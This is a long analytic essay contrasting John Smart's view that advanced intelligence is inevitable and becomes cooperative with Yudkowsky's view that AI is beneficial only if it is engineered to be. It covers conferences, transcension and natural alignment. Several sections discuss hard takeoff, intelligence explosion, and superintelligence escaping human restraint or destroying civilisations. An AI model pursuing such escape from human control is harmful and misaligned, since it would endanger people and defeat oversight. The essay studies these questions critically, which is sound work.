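# John Smart's developmental singularity and Eliezer Yudkowsky's engineered Friendly AI

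## The Accelerating Change conferences and the dispute over the singularity

The technological singularity is the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and begins to drive further change. In the early 2000s, two small American non-profits treated it as a real prospect for the coming decades. John Smart, a futurist, led the Acceleration Studies Foundation (ASF). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Smart thought the singularity was a near-inevitable stage in the development of the universe, and he expected intelligence to become more cooperative as it advanced. Yudkowsky thought a machine mind would be benevolent only if someone succeeded in making it benevolent.

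### Three schools of singularity thought

SIAI defined the singularity broadly. Emerson (2004), writing in the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, described it as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, whether through AI, brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering or the computer emulation of a scanned brain. A mind only slightly smarter than people would meet that definition, while a superintelligence would be far better than any human at nearly every mental task. The first is usually thought to lead to the second, if it does, through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which a machine improves its own ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky credits the term to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about "ultraintelligent" machines in 1965.

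People often meant different things by "the singularity". In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted their views into three groups and gave each a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates Yudkowsky named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
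| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and produce a future different in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart can predict a superhuman one, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop | The loop runs away and reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

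Yudkowsky argued that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts both other schools. The Event Horizon school holds that nobody can make such a forecast, and the Intelligence Explosion school holds that the curve would steepen once machines did the research.

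The strong claim of Yudkowsky's own school rests on an analogy with nuclear fission. If each improvement in a machine's intelligence leads, on average, to *k* further improvements of similar size, one improvement yields *k*ⁿ new ones in the *n*th round. If *k* is 0.5, the whole series adds up to two improvements. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings about 117. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether *k* exceeds one and for how long, but Yudkowsky offered no estimate of *k* in the essay. Yudkowsky also presented the three schools in September 2007 at the second Singularity Summit, SIAI's annual conference. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reports hearing there that speed matters too, since a brain running a million times faster would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

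Placing Smart in the first row is accurate but incomplete. Chou's notes, *John Smart* (2003), record a talk that Smart gave to about 30 people at a Stanford student residence in May 2003. Smart divided the centuries since 1390 into technological cycles, each roughly ten years shorter than the last, and arrived at a singularity around 2060. Forecasting a date in this way fits Yudkowsky's description. But the first row leaves out Smart's larger hypothesis, a "developmental singularity" in which accelerating change carries intelligence into ever denser forms, and no other row in Yudkowsky's essay covers it.

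### The three Stanford meetings

Smart started the website SingularityWatch.com in 1999, according to Edge's *John Smart*, and then a non-profit, the Institute for Accelerating Change, which had renamed itself the Acceleration Studies Foundation by the autumn of 2004. Chou dates the institute's founding to 2002, but the foundation's archival website gives 2003. The earlier date seems better, because Chou was writing within a year or so of the founding and Smart was already lecturing as the institute's chairman in May 2003. The institute may have incorporated or held its first conference in 2003.

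The institute held its first Accelerating Change conference at Stanford University on 12–14 September 2003. It planned for 24 speakers and 250 attendees, according to the July press release, reprinted by Nanotechnology Now as *Accelerating Change* (2003). About 300 people came. Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known forecaster of exponential technological progress, gave the keynote, and the biologist Michael Denton and the philosopher Ilkka Tuomi appeared as critics. The three argued about graphs and about whether machines were approaching the qualities of living things. K. Eric Drexler spoke on nanotechnology and Ben Goertzel on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human thought. The journalist Robert Wright examined the growth of cooperation in human societies, a subject close to Smart's thesis.

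For the second meeting, on 5–7 November 2004, the theme was "Physical Space, Virtual Space, and Interface". In ASF's *Accelerating Change 2004 Debates* (2004) the organisers announced three contests:

- The writer David Brin and Brad Templeton, chairman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, on the costs and benefits of a transparent society. Brin thought that people could have more openness without trading freedom for security; Templeton asked whether they could still avoid all-pervasive surveillance.
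- Four people from the online games business on real money in virtual economies.
- Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, and the game designer Will Wright on whether smarter interfaces augment human capacities or let them wither.

None of the three concerned the safety of advanced AI.

The theme of the third conference, held from 16 to 18 September 2005, was AI and "intelligence amplification", the use of technology to make people more capable. ASF advertised 45 speakers and 350 attendees in its *Banners and Promo Blurbs* (2005), though its newsletter that month gave an expected attendance of 300. Kurzweil and Vinge were the leading names. Smart spoke on "How to Be a Tech Futurist", and Peter Norvig of Google spoke on AI as a go-between for authors and learners. ASF's *Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) describes a debate about how soon people would be able to converse with a search engine,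 with 2015 as the proposed date.

Udell (2005), who spoke at the conference, writes in *Accelerating Change 2005* that so many slides showed exponential curves that people began joking about the exponential growth of exponential-curve slides. Some of the audience wanted to hear about true machine intelligence. They were unhappy when Norvig said that Google's system cleverly mediated between intelligent people, and again when the entrepreneur Scott Rafer doubted that strong AI would arrive in their lifetimes.

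These conferences covered technology broadly, and the singularity was one subject among several. Smart listed eight key questions for attendees in ASF's *Brief Overview* (2005), and the fifth was "What is the 'technological singularity' hypothesis?" The series stopped after that year, and ASF still describes it in *Accelerating Change* as "on hiatus since 2005".

### Vinge's talk on hard and soft takeoff

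The talk that came closest to the later debate about AI risk was Vinge's, in 2005. Vinge was a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, and Yudkowsky credits him with coining "singularity" in its technological sense. (Vinge's own slides point further back, to a 1958 tribute that records John von Neumann using the word about technological progress.)

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, asked how long the transition to superhuman intelligence would take. A soft takeoff would last years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff would come without obvious warning and be over very quickly, perhaps in less than 100 hours. Vinge saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one. It would resemble an avalanche or an earthquake, and might be impossible to plan for rationally.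 An innocent experiment or the climax of an arms race could set it off.

Vinge thought that banning research would be futile and that it was better to pursue intelligence amplification alongside AI. Thousands of researchers were already working on amplification, he argued, and it might let people keep up as the singularity approached. Combined with the internet, it could also get very large numbers of thoughtful people working on the problem. He conceded that this might not slow the transition at all. His friend Mike Gannis objected that humans carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" from evolution, so amplified humans might be more dangerous than machines designed from scratch. Vinge accepted the point and proposed two partial remedies: strongly encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and sharing the benefits as widely as possible.

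Two features of Vinge's talk fit poorly with the Event Horizon label. First, he called the world beyond the singularity "intrinsically less knowable", which is much weaker than absolutely unpredictable, and he would have had no grounds for preferring one takeoff to another if he had thought the outcome wholly opaque. Second, he did not think the singularity was certain. It might not happen if, for example, the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would yield only linear progress in what programs can do. Vinge concluded that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing" but was the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon.

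### Contacts between the two organisations

The clearest link between ASF and SIAI is Tyler Emerson. On 4 September 2003, as vice president of Smart's institute, he advertised the first Stanford meeting on SL4 in a post titled *The World's First Singularity Conference* (Emerson, 2003). SL4 was a mailing list about superintelligent AI and related subjects, and Yudkowsky and other SIAI people were active on it. List readers could get $50 off the $395 fee. Emerson's subject line included the word "singularity", which was not in the conference's official name. Six months later, in March 2004, SIAI announced Emerson as its executive director. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on SIAI, records that Emerson had co-organised the first conference with Smart, which agrees with the title in the SL4 posting.

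Others were involved with both the conferences and SIAI. Nick Bostrom and Christine Peterson, both on the 2003 speaker list, became the first two members of SIAI's advisory board in October 2004, and Kurzweil joined them later that year. Goertzel became SIAI's director of research in 2007. Some ordinary attendees at Stanford also knew SIAI's arguments. In ASF's *Participant Statements* (2004), a set of 33 optional self-descriptions, Peter McCluskey wrote that AI creates big risks, cited Yudkowsky on them and listed the Singularity Institute among the organisations he supported. Gregor Rothfuss considered "the creation of friendly AI to be key". They were a small minority; most of the others wrote about topics such as privacy, social software, education or life extension.

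There is no sign that Yudkowsky took part in any of the three meetings. He is not among the 18 of 24 speakers named in Emerson's 2003 announcement, and he does not appear in the 2004 participant statements or the speaker list in ASF's *Accelerating Change 2005 kicks off in 10 days* (2005). Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists an SIAI presentation on AI and existential risk at Stanford in 2005, but does not connect it with Smart's conference. Yudkowsky could have been in the audience, since SIAI had moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area that February.

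The two men did share a programme the following year, at the first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford on 13 May 2006. SIAI, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the summit. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists Smart's talk "Searching for the Big Picture: Systems Theories of Accelerating Change" and Yudkowsky's "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion". A talk by the philosopher Max More, "Will Superintelligence come with Superwisdom?", addressed almost exactly the point on which they differed. The programme also lists two panel discussions without naming the participants, so Smart and Yudkowsky may have answered each other there. No direct exchange between them has come to light, so their disagreement is known only from their published positions.

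Yudkowsky did argue at length with other critics. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, disputed SIAI's guidelines on Friendly AI (Yudkowsky's term for AI designed to be, and to stay, beneficial to humanity) on the SL4 list, and collected the messages in *SIAI critique*. He objected that a mind can derive values only from other values. Goertzel suggested during that argument that much of the disagreement came from how quickly each side expected the singularity to develop, a question Vinge also raised.

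### Three questions in one dispute

The quarrel between Smart's view and Yudkowsky's contains three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

In 2003 Smart spoke of "unavoidable accelerating trends", while Vinge thought that the singularity might never happen. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that people can build a self-improving machine and probably will, not that the singularity is inevitable. A reader could accept everything Smart says about inevitability and still expect the result to be a disaster.

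The two positions conflict over whether minds become more cooperative as they become more capable. If they do, even a hard takeoff is somewhat less frightening. Otherwise, the future may depend, as Yudkowsky put it, on "the goals of the first mind smart enough to self-improve".

Both men wanted people to act, and neither organisation was calling for a halt. Smart closed the May 2003 talk by asking what control people have over increasingly autonomous computation, and he urged attendees at the conferences to help guide the change. In 2004, SIAI wanted to speed AI up and was recruiting programmers to build the first general AI, but its stated policy was not to start building until it had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity.

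## Smart's argument that the singularity is a stage of cosmic development

Smart argues that the singularity is inevitable by comparing the universe to a growing organism. Embryos of the same species pass through much the same stages and become adults that can reproduce. Smart thinks the universe has a life cycle too, and that the rise of machine intelligence is one of its stages. He proposes that at the end of the cycle, intelligence enters black holes, through which the universe reproduces.

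Smart developed the argument over about a decade. Prisco's *Practical Cosmology* (2002) summarised a paper from the same year in which Smart used the argument to explain why nobody has found extraterrestrial civilisations. The longest version is Smart's *Evo Devo Universe?* (2009), a chapter in Dick and Lupisella's NASA volume *Cosmos and Culture*. Smart then applied the idea to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), an article in *Acta Astronautica*.

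Smart acknowledges that his argument is speculative. The chapter presents three models, each a narrower version of the one before: the universe as a processor of information, the universe as an evolving and developing system, and the "developmental singularity", in which intelligence ends in a black-hole-like state. He describes each successive model as "increasingly speculative and poorly grounded". He also drops the hyphen from "evo devo" to distinguish his "speculative philosophy" from the established science of evo-devo biology.

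### Evolution, development and convergence

Smart uses "evolution" for change that is random, creative and divergent, and "development" for change that is directional, convergent and predictable to anyone who has seen the cycle before. In Smart's sense, identical twins' similar appearance, rate of maturing and lifespan are examples of development, while the differences in their fingerprints and the fine wiring of their brains are examples of evolution.

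Smart proposes as a rule of thumb that about 95 percent of what happens in a complex system is evolutionary and 5 percent is developmental. One of his examples is the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, in which perhaps 2–3 percent of roughly 13,000 genes direct development. He does not know why the ratio should hold elsewhere, and he allows that scientists may find evolutionary processes easier to describe. If he is right, most of the future is unpredictable, but a few large milestones, including the singularity, can be predicted.

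Smart looks for such milestones outside the embryo in convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has documented many cases, including eyes and jointed limbs. Chance may produce the first streamlined fin, but the physics of water then preserves that shape in any lineage that needs to swim fast. Smart calls such features ratchets. He argues that two Earth-like planets would share many of these forms, even though almost all their species would differ. His list of convergent features also includes language and tool use, so he expects intelligence and technology to appear on both planets.

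The evidence that evolution repeatedly produces similar results is much stronger for eyes and fins, which have arisen many times on Earth, than for a species that builds computers, which has arisen once. Smart suggests testing the general claim with simulations and long experiments on fast-breeding bacteria, such as Richard Lenski's work with *E. coli*. These could show how often evolution repeats itself under those conditions, but would provide little evidence about how often it leads to technology.

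### STEM compression

Convergence gives Smart milestones but no overall direction. For that he relies on STEM compression, which he called MEST compression in 2003. This is the claimed tendency of leading systems to use less space, time, energy and matter for each unit of computation. They become denser, so that more happens in a given volume, mass or period, and more efficient, so that each computation uses fewer resources. Buckminster Fuller had described something similar as "ephemeralization", or doing more with less.

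Smart argues that the most complex systems have occupied ever smaller regions of space, from galaxies to stars, planets, living things and cities, with computers next. He also argues that major events have come closer together in time, citing 15 lists of key events that Kurzweil compiled, all of which show acceleration. He concedes that each author's choice of events was subjective, but argues that the shared pattern is not. The agreement between the lists is weak evidence, because people know the recent past in more detail, so a list of key events would probably cluster near the present even if change were steady. The spatial trend also depends on what one counts as the system, since transistors have shrunk but the machines that train leading AI models fill whole buildings.

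For energy, Smart uses the work of the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who wrote the opening chapter of Dick and Lupisella's volume. Chaisson measures complexity by energy rate density, which is the power flowing through a system divided by its mass. His unit is the erg per second per gram, and one watt per kilogram equals 10,000 of these. The table shows the energy rate density of four cases, calculated from round figures.

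| System | Power | Mass | Energy rate density (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 2.0 × 10³⁰ kg | 1.9 |
| Human brain | 20 W | 1.4 kg | 140,000 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell AI chips | 120,000 W | 1,360 kg | 880,000 |
| Silicon of one Blackwell chip | 1,000 W | about 3 g | 3.3 billion |

The results for the Sun and the brain agree with Chaisson's figures of 2 and 150,000. The result for AI depends on how much of the hardware is counted. The bare silicon exceeds the brain by a factor of about 23,000, but the whole rack, including the cooling and wiring the chips need, exceeds it by a factor of only six. Smart's table lists a 1990s Pentium II at 10¹¹, thirty times the figure for the far more capable modern chip. A Pentium II drew roughly 40 watts, so it would have to weigh four milligrams to reach that value, which means the figure must leave out nearly all of the chip's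 mass.

Jet engines pose a deeper difficulty. On the list Smart showed at Stanford in May 2003, which Chou copied down, jets score 10⁸, nearly 700 times the brain's score, yet they don't learn. Energy rate density therefore measures how intensively a system uses energy, which doesn't require intelligence. Chaisson offers it as a measure of complexity and thinks organised systems use an optimum amount of energy, enough to sustain them but not enough to destroy them.

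Smart goes further and treats the measure almost as a rate of learning. He puts autonomous computers at 10¹² and human society at about 10⁵, a ratio of ten million, and infers that such computers might repeat 500 million years of animal evolution in 50 years. The jet engine example undermines that inference. His figures are also imprecise, since the same chapter elsewhere puts modern society at perhaps 10⁷.

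Efficiency suits computers better, because it means computation per joule, which engineers have improved enormously. But one part of STEM compression can rise while the other falls. Halving a chip's power without slowing it down or changing its weight makes it more efficient but halves its energy rate density. Until Smart says how to weigh the two, almost any change in a computer's energy use could count as compression. He agrees that the models need to become "much more quantifiable and predictive".

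Chaisson does not share Smart's conclusion either. He writes that his rising curves imply neither progress nor inevitability, and he thinks human civilisation may be a passing event.

### The 2003 calendar and doubts about acceleration

In the May 2003 talk Smart put dates on the coming stages. Chou's notes describe them as follows.

| Period | What Smart expected |
|---|---|
| 1990–2020 (30 years) | The first internet, early evolutionary computing, weak nanotechnology |
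| 2020–2040 (20 years) | Networks that people operate through language, early "personality capture", adaptive robots |
| 2040–2050 (10 years) | Significant but still limited autonomy in AI, and deeper human dependence on it |
| 2050–2060 (10 years) | Machines that repair, direct and improve themselves with less and less human help |
| About 2060 | An AI claims self-awareness, and the full uploading of human minds begins |

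Smart derived his date of 2060 from a rule, not a measurement. If the first cycle starts in 1390 and lasts 110 years, and each later cycle is ten years shorter than the one before, the cycles last 660 years in total and end in 2050. Smart reached 2060 by adding a second ten-year cycle. He decided by judgement alone where one technological revolution ends and the next begins.

As of December 2026, Smart's predicted dates have proved right for language and too late for autonomy. People now operate computers by talking to them, as he expected for the 2020s. In the 2009 chapter he also forecast a conversational interface, built "bottom-up" from the statistics of language, within about a decade. His description was good, but his date was a few years too early, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

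The kind of autonomy Smart expected in the 2040s has already arrived. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Uploading and personality capture of the kind he described have not advanced as quickly. He also expected much from evolvable hardware and evolutionary computing, but the main advances came from training large neural networks. This record supports his belief that change would be fast, but not his timetable, and it cannot show that the outcome was inevitable.

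Ilkka Tuomi, a critic of Smart's who spoke at the 2003 conference, had doubted the acceleration itself. He argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the common versions of that law did not fit the history of chips. Michael Denton, the other critic there, had attacked the comparison between machines and organisms, arguing in the essay *Organism and Machine* (2002) that living things form and reproduce themselves as wholes, while people assemble machines from separate parts. Denton's objection matters because Smart treats technology as the next level of life. Smart grants that computers still depend on human society to reproduce, but he expects them to outgrow that dependence.

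The physicist Jonathan Huebner posed a more direct challenge in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). He counted important innovations per year, divided them by world population, and found that the rate had peaked in 1873. This result depends largely on dividing by population. Population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so the total number of innovations could rise while the number per person fell.

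Smart accepts part of the finding, suggesting that a declining share of what people produce may be truly new. He expects every system to slow down as it exhausts its possibilities, citing animal body plans, which stopped appearing about 550 million years ago. He thinks the leading edge of innovation has moved to machines, where progress continues to accelerate but most people cannot follow it. That reply seemed convenient in 2009, but it looks more plausible now that AI systems produce new results in mathematics. Still, if slowing human innovation and accelerating machine innovation both confirm the theory, only a slowdown in both would count against it.

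### Reproducing universes and black holes

Smart thinks that each computing technology grows until it reaches its limits and a denser one replaces it. He argues that the densest possible one is a black hole. He takes this idea from the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated what an ideal computer of that density could do. Ordinary computers lose time moving data between processor and memory. In Lloyd's black hole, a signal crosses the whole system in about the time it takes to flip one bit. Smart cites early work suggesting that civilisation could reach the physical limits of computing within hundreds of years.

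A second physicist, Lee Smolin, gives the black holes a function. Many constants of nature seem finely adjusted to permit stars, chemistry and life, and Smolin sought an explanation in natural selection:

1. Every black hole gives rise to a new universe.
2. The constants of the new universe differ slightly and at random from those of its parent.
3. Universes whose constants favour black holes leave more descendants.
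4. After many generations, most universes are therefore good at producing black holes.

By the mid-1990s, Smolin's team had varied eight of about twenty constants in simple simulations. Our universe, which has hundreds of trillions of black holes, appeared to be well adjusted for making them.

Smart adds a role for intelligence to Smolin's theory, as the cosmologist Edward Harrison and the complexity theorist James Gardner had done before him. In Smart's version, civilisations that turn themselves into black holes would merge, compete and pass on what they had learned to the next universe. Gardner imagined that they would engineer that universe, but Smart thinks they could alter it only slightly. He likens it to a developing organism, which large changes usually kill.

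The merging would take a very long time by outside clocks. Smart cites a prediction that the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours will collapse into one galaxy in 50 to 100 billion years. He argues that intelligences in black holes would barely notice the wait, because gravity slows time there relative to the rest of the universe. The physics is doubtful. A clock held just outside a black hole does run slow, but holding it there takes a great deal of energy. According to general relativity, anything that falls into a non-rotating black hole reaches the centre within about 15 microseconds for each solar mass the hole contains. Smart hopes that structures smaller than atoms could enter intact, but they would have almost no time to think.

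A more basic problem is that we can observe only one universe. Biologists can predict an embryo's next stage because they have watched many other embryos go through it. Smart's own definition of development includes a repeating cycle, but nobody has seen a universe reproduce. He answers that stars, organisms and technologies all replicate with variation, so the simplest assumption is that the universe does too. But parts can reproduce when the whole does not, as bacteria do in a pond. Smart hopes that simulations will eventually substitute for observations of other universes, though he accepts that current science cannot build such simulations. He calls the evo devo hypothesis a "just so" story, to be treated with caution until someone can evaluate it objectively.

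### The silence of the sky

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, if intelligent life is common, nobody has seen any sign of it. Smart answers with the transcension hypothesis, which holds that all sufficiently advanced civilisations go into "inner space" and leave the visible universe. As Prisco summarised the 2002 paper, a civilisation that can contact others or expand outwards soon learns how to transcend, and does so. Smart also expects advanced civilisations not to broadcast, because a one-way message would make its recipients more alike, leaving them less to learn from one another when they met.

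The title of the 2012 article states that such civilisations "invariably" leave. A single civilisation that spread across the galaxy would refute that claim, taken literally. Such expansion may not be hard. *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, estimated that about six hours of the Sun's output could power the launch of probes to every galaxy within reach. David Brin had already objected to explanations of this type in *The Great Silence* (1983), arguing that diversity tends to prevail unless something enforces conformity. Smart believes that the physics of computation enforces this conformity.

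He also allows for exceptions. Civilisations that stayed in ordinary space would be "developmental failures", which are very rare late in an organism's development. Evo Devo Universe, the research community around Smart's ideas, gives the example of human pregnancy, in which the miscarriage rate falls from 40% in week 1 to 0.1% in week 42.

Even a 0.1% failure rate would be far too high. Smart cites estimates of between one and a million technical civilisations in the Milky Way and leans towards the high end. If a million civilisations each had a 0.1% chance of failing to transcend, about 1,000 would remain in ordinary space. For an even chance that none did, the failure rate would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. Pregnancy is only an analogy, and civilisations could be far more reliable than embryos. There could also be far fewer than a million of them, and some might remain in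 ordinary space without expanding. But a civilisation that did expand would become highly visible instead of dying as a failed embryo does.

### Tests and where they stand

Smart deserves credit for making predictions whose failure would count against his argument. One is that the density and efficiency of computing on Earth will keep rising at an accelerating rate until they reach physical limits. A long stall before then would be evidence against his argument, but continued progress would only weakly support it, since chipmakers have commercial reasons to improve their chips anyway.

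The radio test uses leakage, the faint signals that escape from radar, radio and television. Smart predicts that every civilisation's leakage will stop as it passes through its own singularity. To check this, astronomers would have to detect some civilisations and then watch their leakage stop, but they have not yet confirmed a detection.

Smart's article also predicts that planets with signs of life will be much rarer in an inner ring of the galaxy's habitable zone than farther out. The older civilisations should lie in that ring, and they should already have gone. To test this, astronomers would need to survey planets for signs of life across a large part of the galaxy, and so far the Earth is the only planet where life is confirmed. Even a clear shortage would be ambiguous, because exploding stars are more common towards the galactic centre and could have sterilised planets there.

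The chapter also suggests that astronomers might detect extremely compact objects travelling from the habitable zone towards the galactic centre to merge, because their gravity would bend the light of stars behind them. Smart considers such travel less likely than a passive wait for the galaxies to collapse.

Smart has kept the wider theory, and by December 2021 he was developing it with the philosopher Clément Vidal, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021). For now the main evidence is the silence itself, which doesn't favor his theory over the many others that predict it. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* contrasts transcension with the views that aliens never existed or that they destroyed themselves. A preprint, *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026), attributes the silence to "a kind of unconstrained transcension", whereas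 in Smart's version development constrains every civilization to transcend.

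## Smart's argument that advanced intelligence becomes cooperative

Since at least 2003, Smart has expected advanced machines to behave ethically, but his reasons have changed. At first he treated ethical restraint as part of how complex systems develop. By 2021 he attributed it to the growth of networks. In a series of essays begun by 2022, he argued that AI will be safe only if its designers copy the methods of living things, which brings him closer to Yudkowsky's view.

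### From constrained machines to network ethics

In the May 2003 talk, Smart predicted that "highly ethically constrained autonomous intelligence" would help drive the uploading of human minds from about 2060. Two of the slides Chou lists, titled "Interdependence" and "Immunity", present these as general properties of complex systems. The idea seems to be that the parts of such a system come to need one another, and that the system acquires defences against parts that harm it. Chou's notes don't explain what would select ethical machines, or why their ethics would extend to people. Smart expected safety and oversight to be among society's central concerns around 2050, so he did not think safety would come automatically.

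Smart's mechanism in "The Goodness of the Universe" (2021) is selection acting on networks, meaning large sets of parts that communicate and adjust to one another, such as an ecosystem or a civilisation. Individuals die and species go extinct, but life as a whole has persisted for more than three billion years. Smart thinks ethics and empathy hold human networks together, and both grow in the leading networks "apparently as a direct function of their complexity". A network of advanced machines would be more complex than any before it, so it should also be more ethical, and people would benefit because they belong to it.

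Smart expects every member of a network to share a few ethical instincts, such as reciprocity and the search for dealings that benefit both sides, and only the majority to share a larger set. He thinks the majority can police the rest, as democracies police criminals, so his argument does not require every member to be good. Policing works among people because no criminal is stronger than everyone else combined, but it might not work against a machine that had gone through a hard takeoff.

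Smart concedes that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs", and is cautious about acting on them. The essay was partly a tribute to Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian astronomer who had been sending radio greetings to nearby stars since 1999 without asking anyone's permission. Zaitsev believed that any civilisation able to receive them would be morally better than ours. Smart leans the same way, but he thought the most helpful position was David Brin's, that people should debate such messages internationally before anyone sends them.

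### The evidence from human history

Smart's main evidence is the history of violence. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run. A reader called Alex disputed this in the comments under Smart's essay, suggesting that inequality might be a subtler form of violence and that a climate disaster could undo the gains. Alex added that Europe took more than a millennium to recover from the fall of the Western Roman Empire.

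Smart replied that the network survived the fall of Rome. Monks spread practical techniques, water wheels multiplied across Europe and the centre of science moved to the Middle East. Alex answered that travel and trade had become harder and that life in England had got worse for many people, which looks like a network breaking up. Even if Smart is right about technology, his reply does not establish the point about goodness, because a civilisation can preserve its knowledge while most of its people live badly for centuries.

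Smart recommended two other books on violence. Norbert Elias's *The Civilizing Process* (1939) traces growing self-restraint in Europe from about 800 to 1900. Rutger Bregman's *Humankind* (2019), in Smart's account, supports Pinker but corrects him about prehistory. Smart accepts that people were much less violent before the age of empires than Pinker had thought, and he describes the historical curve as having "more humps" than Pinker showed. But this correction is a serious problem for him. Empires were far more complex than the bands of foragers that came before them, so if they were also more violent, goodness fell for thousands of years while complexity rose, and it is hard to call goodness a direct function of complexity.

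The recent part of the trend could also be due to chance, because very large wars are rare enough to have long gaps between them. Aaron Clauset calculated in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out statistically from the earlier pattern.

Pinker's explanations for the decline in violence may matter more for AI than the decline itself. He attributes much of it to states that punish violence and to trade, which makes other people more valuable alive than dead. Both work between parties that fear or need one another, so they would restrain a superintelligence only as long as it had something to fear or gain from people.

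### Survivors and averages

Alex also accused Smart of survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Smart had compared civilisations to embryos, which miscarry less often as they mature. He replied that he was describing a survival curve, meaning the odds that an organism of a given age will go on living. Those odds could improve both because defective embryos die early and because the remaining ones become better regulated as they grow. Smart's intuition was that better regulation matters more.

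Early deaths can produce the same curve on their own. Suppose half of all embryos have a defect that kills 50% of them each week, and the other half face no risk. The average death rate will be 25% in the first week, 17% in the second and 10% in the third, although no individual embryo has become any safer. Biologists can examine many embryos to find out how much each process contributes, but there is only one civilisation to study.

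Smart's conclusion that networks grow better "on average" and "the longer we survive" has a similar problem. Suppose 100 civilisations build superintelligence, which destroys 60 of them, and the other 40 become steadily kinder. Smart's claim would be true of every survivor, but a civilisation about to build its first superintelligence would still have a 60% chance of destruction. To reassure that civilisation, Smart would have to show that few civilisations fail at this stage.

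Smart's own analogy to embryos gives his argument little support, because embryos fail most often early in development, and a network of advanced AIs would be very new. He could answer that this network is growing inside a much older one that stabilizes it. The Evo-Devo Universe community treats it as an open question whether each major transition leaves life better protected than the last.

### Whether the network would protect people

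A network can succeed even if its members do not survive. Smart told Alex that the great extinctions had destroyed most species but "amazingly little" genetic diversity, and that this diversity was the network that mattered most. He meant this as reassurance, but humanity is a single species, so by that standard the network could remain largely intact after an event that killed every human.

Cooperation within a group is also weak evidence of how the group treats outsiders. Colonial empires depended on close cooperation among the colonisers. Modern societies, which Smart regards as the most ethical so far, kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Human concern for animals has grown, and a more advanced ethics might extend further. But the need to hold a network together does not show that advanced minds would hold such values.

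Smart (2026) offers a better answer in an essay on resilience in the age of AI. He lists a series of networks, from self-replicating chemistry through cells, brains and human culture to AI, and points out that as new ones emerged, the older ones survived and reorganised into a closer partnership. He thinks people will keep their place by merging gradually with AIs that know their values and act for them.

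Biology gives this argument some support, but organisms that cooperate can lose their independence. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry observed that entities which could reproduce independently before a transition can often reproduce afterwards only as part of a larger whole. Mitochondria, which power our cells, descend from free-living bacteria. Human mitochondria have 37 genes, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands. Few people would want humanity to survive with a similar loss of independence.

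The partnership also depends on each side needing the other. In 2003 Smart expected machines to need less and less human support from about 2050. In the 2021 exchange he acknowledged that if biology falls millions of times behind in speed of learning, "the ethics and goals of the postbiologicals will drive the future". He expects such machines to use resources very efficiently, which might give them less reason to compete with people. But this is a weak reason for them to leave humanity alone, because total use of computing has grown enormously as computing has become more efficient.

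### Natural alignment

Smart's later thesis, natural alignment, is that AI becomes safe by copying the evolutionary and developmental methods of living things. He planned a seven-part series on it with Nakul Gupta. In *Danko Nikolic and John Smart on AI, Practopoiesis, and Autopoiesis*, Danaylov (2022) summarises the thesis as saying that designers will have to imitate both brains and the way genes build bodies if they want AI that is "smart, wise, and safe".

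The series treats alignment as a sequence of problems, according to the newsletter directory Reletter. Designers must first create AI minds that are emotionally intelligent and psychologically healthy. Those minds must build empathy from their emotions, logic and models of themselves and others, and then turn that empathy into shared rules of conduct. The last element is immunity. Smart and Gupta think no long-term strategy is better than "empathy, ethics, and immunity under selection".

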